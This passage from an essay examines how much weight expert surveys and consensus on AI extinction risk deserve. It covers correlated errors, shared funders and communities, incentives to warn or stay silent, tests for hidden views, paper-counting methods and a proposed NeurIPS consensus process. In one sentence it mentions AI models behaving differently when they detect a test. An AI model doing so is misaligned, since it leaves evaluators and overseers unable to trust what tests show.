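As the number of experts grows, the result approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, even a million experts are worth no more than 10 independent ones, because a tenth of the variance in each person's error comes from something they all share. Adding experts whose errors have different sources helps more than adding more of the same kind. If the 1,000 experts came from two groups of 500, with no correlation between the groups' errors, they would be worth about 20 independent opinions instead of 10.

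The formula assumes that all experts are equally accurate, every pair is equally correlated, and their errors average out to zero over many questions. Clemen and Winkler focused on errors that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Estimates of AI risk fit these assumptions badly. A few very high answers pull up the mean, some respondents know far more than others, and close colleagues probably share more errors than strangers. The figure of 10 therefore illustrates how quickly extra opinions lose value, but is not an estimate of the number of independent views about AI.

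The formula uses the correlation between experts' errors, which is easy to confuse with the correlation between their opinions. Two accurate thermometers give readings that rise and fall together because both track the temperature, even if their errors are unrelated. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes a study in which 13 staff at *Time* magazine forecast sales of advertising pages. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations from 0.76 to 0.97 in medicine, economics and sport. Some of that agreement presumably reflects shared knowledge. If the *Time* staff's errors had also been correlated at 0.60, the 13 of them would have been worth about 1.6 independent forecasters.

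Nobody can measure how correlated experts' errors about extinction are, because there is no outcome to compare their answers with. Forecasts on questions that have since been resolved are a rough substitute. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recruited AI experts and superforecasters in very different ways, but both groups underestimated AI progress, which shows that even dissimilar groups can make the same mistake. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) compared expert panels' judgments with outcomes and found that agreement within a panel did not predict how well it performed.

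Miller points out, however, that scientists who divide up the work and criticise each other can learn more than people working alone, although their views then depend on one another. For a large group, the variance of the average error is roughly ρ × σ², where ρ is the correlation between individual errors and σ² is their variance. If discussion halves σ² but doubles ρ, the average is no more accurate than before. Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* finds mixed evidence on discussion, with some studies showing that it leads groups toward the truth and others that it makes them more extreme. A sensible compromise is to record everyone's answers before they talk, as Delphi studies do, and again afterwards, and publish both sets.

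### Money, workplaces and reading

Experts' views might move together not only because of self-selection into safety research, but also because the experts may depend on the same donors. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of rough estimates, lists $400 million in AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025. That is more than 70% of the money listed for that year, though some grants may appear twice. The digest's estimates for 2026 imply a share of a little over half, as other funders expand. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is also one of ESPAI's funders.

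A dominant funder can influence opinion without telling anyone what to think. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He advises donors and manages a fund, so he could benefit if money were spread more widely, as he recommends. He also concedes that new foundations might hire people with the same views as the old ones.

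Anthropic staff could become another major source of money. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that all seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* predicts that employees will favour similar causes because they share information, friends and a financial interest in the company. Its author acknowledges that the staff hold diverse views and that government funding is growing. Researchers could test the prediction by checking how many grants go to groups that want Anthropic to slow down or stop.

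Work and social life also overlap. Transformer, which names Coefficient Giving as its main funder, reports that many safety researchers and funders live and work close together in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Many of them publish first on LessWrong, an internet forum, and trace their interest in AI safety to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a community connected by forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Its members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so a government that consulted one expert from each could hear three versions of the same argument.

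These ties matter much less for machine-learning researchers in general. Most recent safety papers at leading conferences have no identifiable link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. Shared influences don't prove that a view is wrong, because a close community may have formed around a correct idea. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) suggests requiring researchers to share their materials and let outsiders verify their claims. That would expose some mistakes, whatever their cause, but it would not change which questions get funded.

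### Incentives to warn and to keep quiet

Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI point out that warnings can advertise a company's products or attract rules that favour established firms. Transformer describes a form of "safety-washing" in which executives call powerful AI potentially catastrophic, then argue that their company must build it first because it is responsible. A rule that applies equally to every company can still burden smaller ones more. For example, a compulsory audit costing $10 million would take up 0.1% of revenue at a developer that brings in $10 billion, but 20% at one that brings in $50 million. Safety researchers also have an incentive to warn of danger, because donors support their work in the belief that the danger is serious.

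Employment and shareholdings, by contrast, give experts reasons not to voice concern. An employee whose warning delays a product may damage their career, annoy colleagues and reduce the value of their own shares. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through research for unflattering implications, which discouraged people from starting projects they might not be allowed to publish. A former researcher there described a "much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides.

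Incentives depend on the statement as well as the speaker. An executive may gain by warning about future AI in general but lose by publishing evidence that the company's current model is unsafe, so the second statement deserves more weight. The September 2026 warnings came from people under both kinds of pressure, so the test for each warning is whether the person would probably have given it even if it were false.

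ESPAI provides a limited check on whether respondents' jobs determine their opinions. The median answers from industry and academia were the same, but a strong incentive in one direction should have produced a gap. However, opposite incentives could cancel out, and "industry" includes many companies that don't build frontier AI.

### Testing whether people are staying silent

Fear of standing out could lead experts to hide disagreement in either direction. A worried academic may say nothing to avoid looking like a crank, and a sceptic at a safety organisation may do the same to avoid offending colleagues and donors. Miller notes that dissenters sometimes hide their views, or express views they do not hold, to protect their group. The idea that this happens on a large scale among AI experts is a hypothesis, and without a test, anyone could use it to dismiss any survey result they disliked.

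Three experiments could test it:

- **Named and anonymous answers.** Researchers tell a random half of the sample that colleagues will see their answers, and promise the other half anonymity. Higher risk estimates from the anonymous half would suggest hidden concern, and lower ones hidden scepticism. If the two halves gave the same answers, that would count against the hypothesis.
- **A list experiment.** One random half sees four harmless statements and reports only how many they agree with. The other half sees the same four plus "My employer should stop training larger models". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% agree with the added statement, though no individual has revealed their view. A much lower figure when researchers ask directly would suggest that people are hiding it.
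- **Guessing the room.** Experts give their own estimate and then guess their colleagues' median. If most say 10% but guess that their colleagues say 1%, people are probably keeping their concern to themselves.

The existing evidence counts against one extreme version of the hypothesis, that most conference authors secretly expect catastrophe. AI Impacts released ESPAI's data only in anonymised form, so respondents had little reason to fear their colleagues' reactions, and their median estimate was still 5%. It should have been far higher if this version were true, unless the most frightened people avoided the survey.

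### Counting papers, as climate researchers did

Climate researchers measured agreement by reading what scientists had published. In 2004 the historian Naomi Oreskes reported on 928 abstracts about "global climate change" and found none that rejected the view that humans were causing recent warming. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues classified nearly 12,000 abstracts. About two thirds took no position on whether humans were causing global warming, and 97% of the rest endorsed the view that they were.

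Critics objected that the 97% describes only a third of the abstracts. Defenders usually reply that scientists rarely restate what their field takes for granted, just as astronomers don't state in each paper that the Earth orbits the Sun. Cook and colleagues also asked authors to rate their own papers, and again got about 97% among the papers that took a position.

A second criticism is that the result depends on the coders' judgement. Miller describes an algorithm meant to avoid this by looking for clusters in the network of citations between papers. It assumes that citing a paper usually signals agreement with it. Other researchers found different clusters once they separated approving citations from critical ones, which again required judgement.

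Miller thinks the method behind Oreskes's count is easy to apply to other subjects. Some of it would work for AI. Researchers could state a precise proposition, publish their search rule, check with the papers' authors and report how many papers take no position. But the climate researchers counted views about a process that instruments had already measured. Much of the argument about AI catastrophe concerns systems that do not exist yet, so researchers cannot check the majority view against a similar record of measurements.

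Silence also means something different in AI papers than in climate papers. A researcher writing about faster image recognition probably leaves out extinction because it is off topic, rather than because they take it for granted. Suppose that out of 1,000 AI abstracts, 960 take no position on catastrophe, 38 warn of it and 2 dismiss it. Counting them as the climate studies do would give 95% agreement, based on 4% of the papers. People who think the danger is imaginary also have little reason to write papers about it.

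A count could still be useful for claims about existing systems, such as whether models behave differently when they detect a test. It would be little help in deciding policy. Even if every expert agreed that humans are warming the planet, a government would still have to decide whether to tax carbon. Likewise, a finding about AI does not settle whether to restrict it.

### Could a conference build a consensus?

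Bommasani proposed in 2025 that NeurIPS build scientific consensus on AI policy, starting with technical questions that laws depend on. These include which tests of AI models are valid, what those tests cost, and how to decide which developers a law covers. President Biden's order on AI used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training, but researchers disagree about whether computing power is a good enough guide to risk.

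He chose NeurIPS for its reputation and reach. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. He suggests trialing three ideas: a working group that meets all year, a track for papers that survey scientists' views or reconcile conflicting evidence, and public debates with surveys before and after the conference. Drawing on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, he recommends reaching agreement through discussion instead of votes and using fixed terms for degrees of likelihood.

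Bommasani accepts that AI researchers are deeply divided, but gives three reasons to seek consensus anyway. Climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before years of effort produced a consensus. People with opposite views can still agree on shared needs, such as better measurement. They can also agree on how to reduce their uncertainty. For example, experts broadly agree on judging openly released models by the risk they add to what already exists, but disagree about how large that added risk is.

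The last two replies are convincing for questions about measurement. The climate precedent is weaker, because climate scientists had a growing record of observations to discuss. In the Persuasion Tournament, four months of discussion without comparable evidence barely changed either side's view of AI risk. More meetings might help experts agree on a wording without adding to what they know.

Some researchers would object that policy is not NeurIPS's job. Bommasani replies that peer review already helps form scientific consensus, that NeurIPS accepts papers on policy, and that the conference's subject matter has always expanded. These are good reasons for NeurIPS to host the discussion. A statement on behalf of the whole field would be a bigger step, and would require members to trust the people who draft it.

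NeurIPS has a more serious problem under Miller's third condition, because AI companies help fund the conference and their staff attend in large numbers and help run it. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this much as it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. But peer review handles them by replacing a reviewer who has ties to a particular author, whereas a threshold for regulation could affect many participants' employers at once. The conference would need a drafting group drawn mostly from outside the industry, and experts from other fields for questions beyond machine learning.

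A search for consensus can also leave out the gravest risks. Critics of the climate panel say it favours expected outcomes that scientists can estimate numerically and plays down extreme ones. Bommasani notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a statement limited to points of agreement could omit the dangers behind the case for early action. His proposed surveys avoid this problem because they can report disagreement in full. NeurIPS could privately survey a random sample of attendees before any debate to learn what they thought independently, then survey them again afterwards to see whether the arguments had changed their minds.
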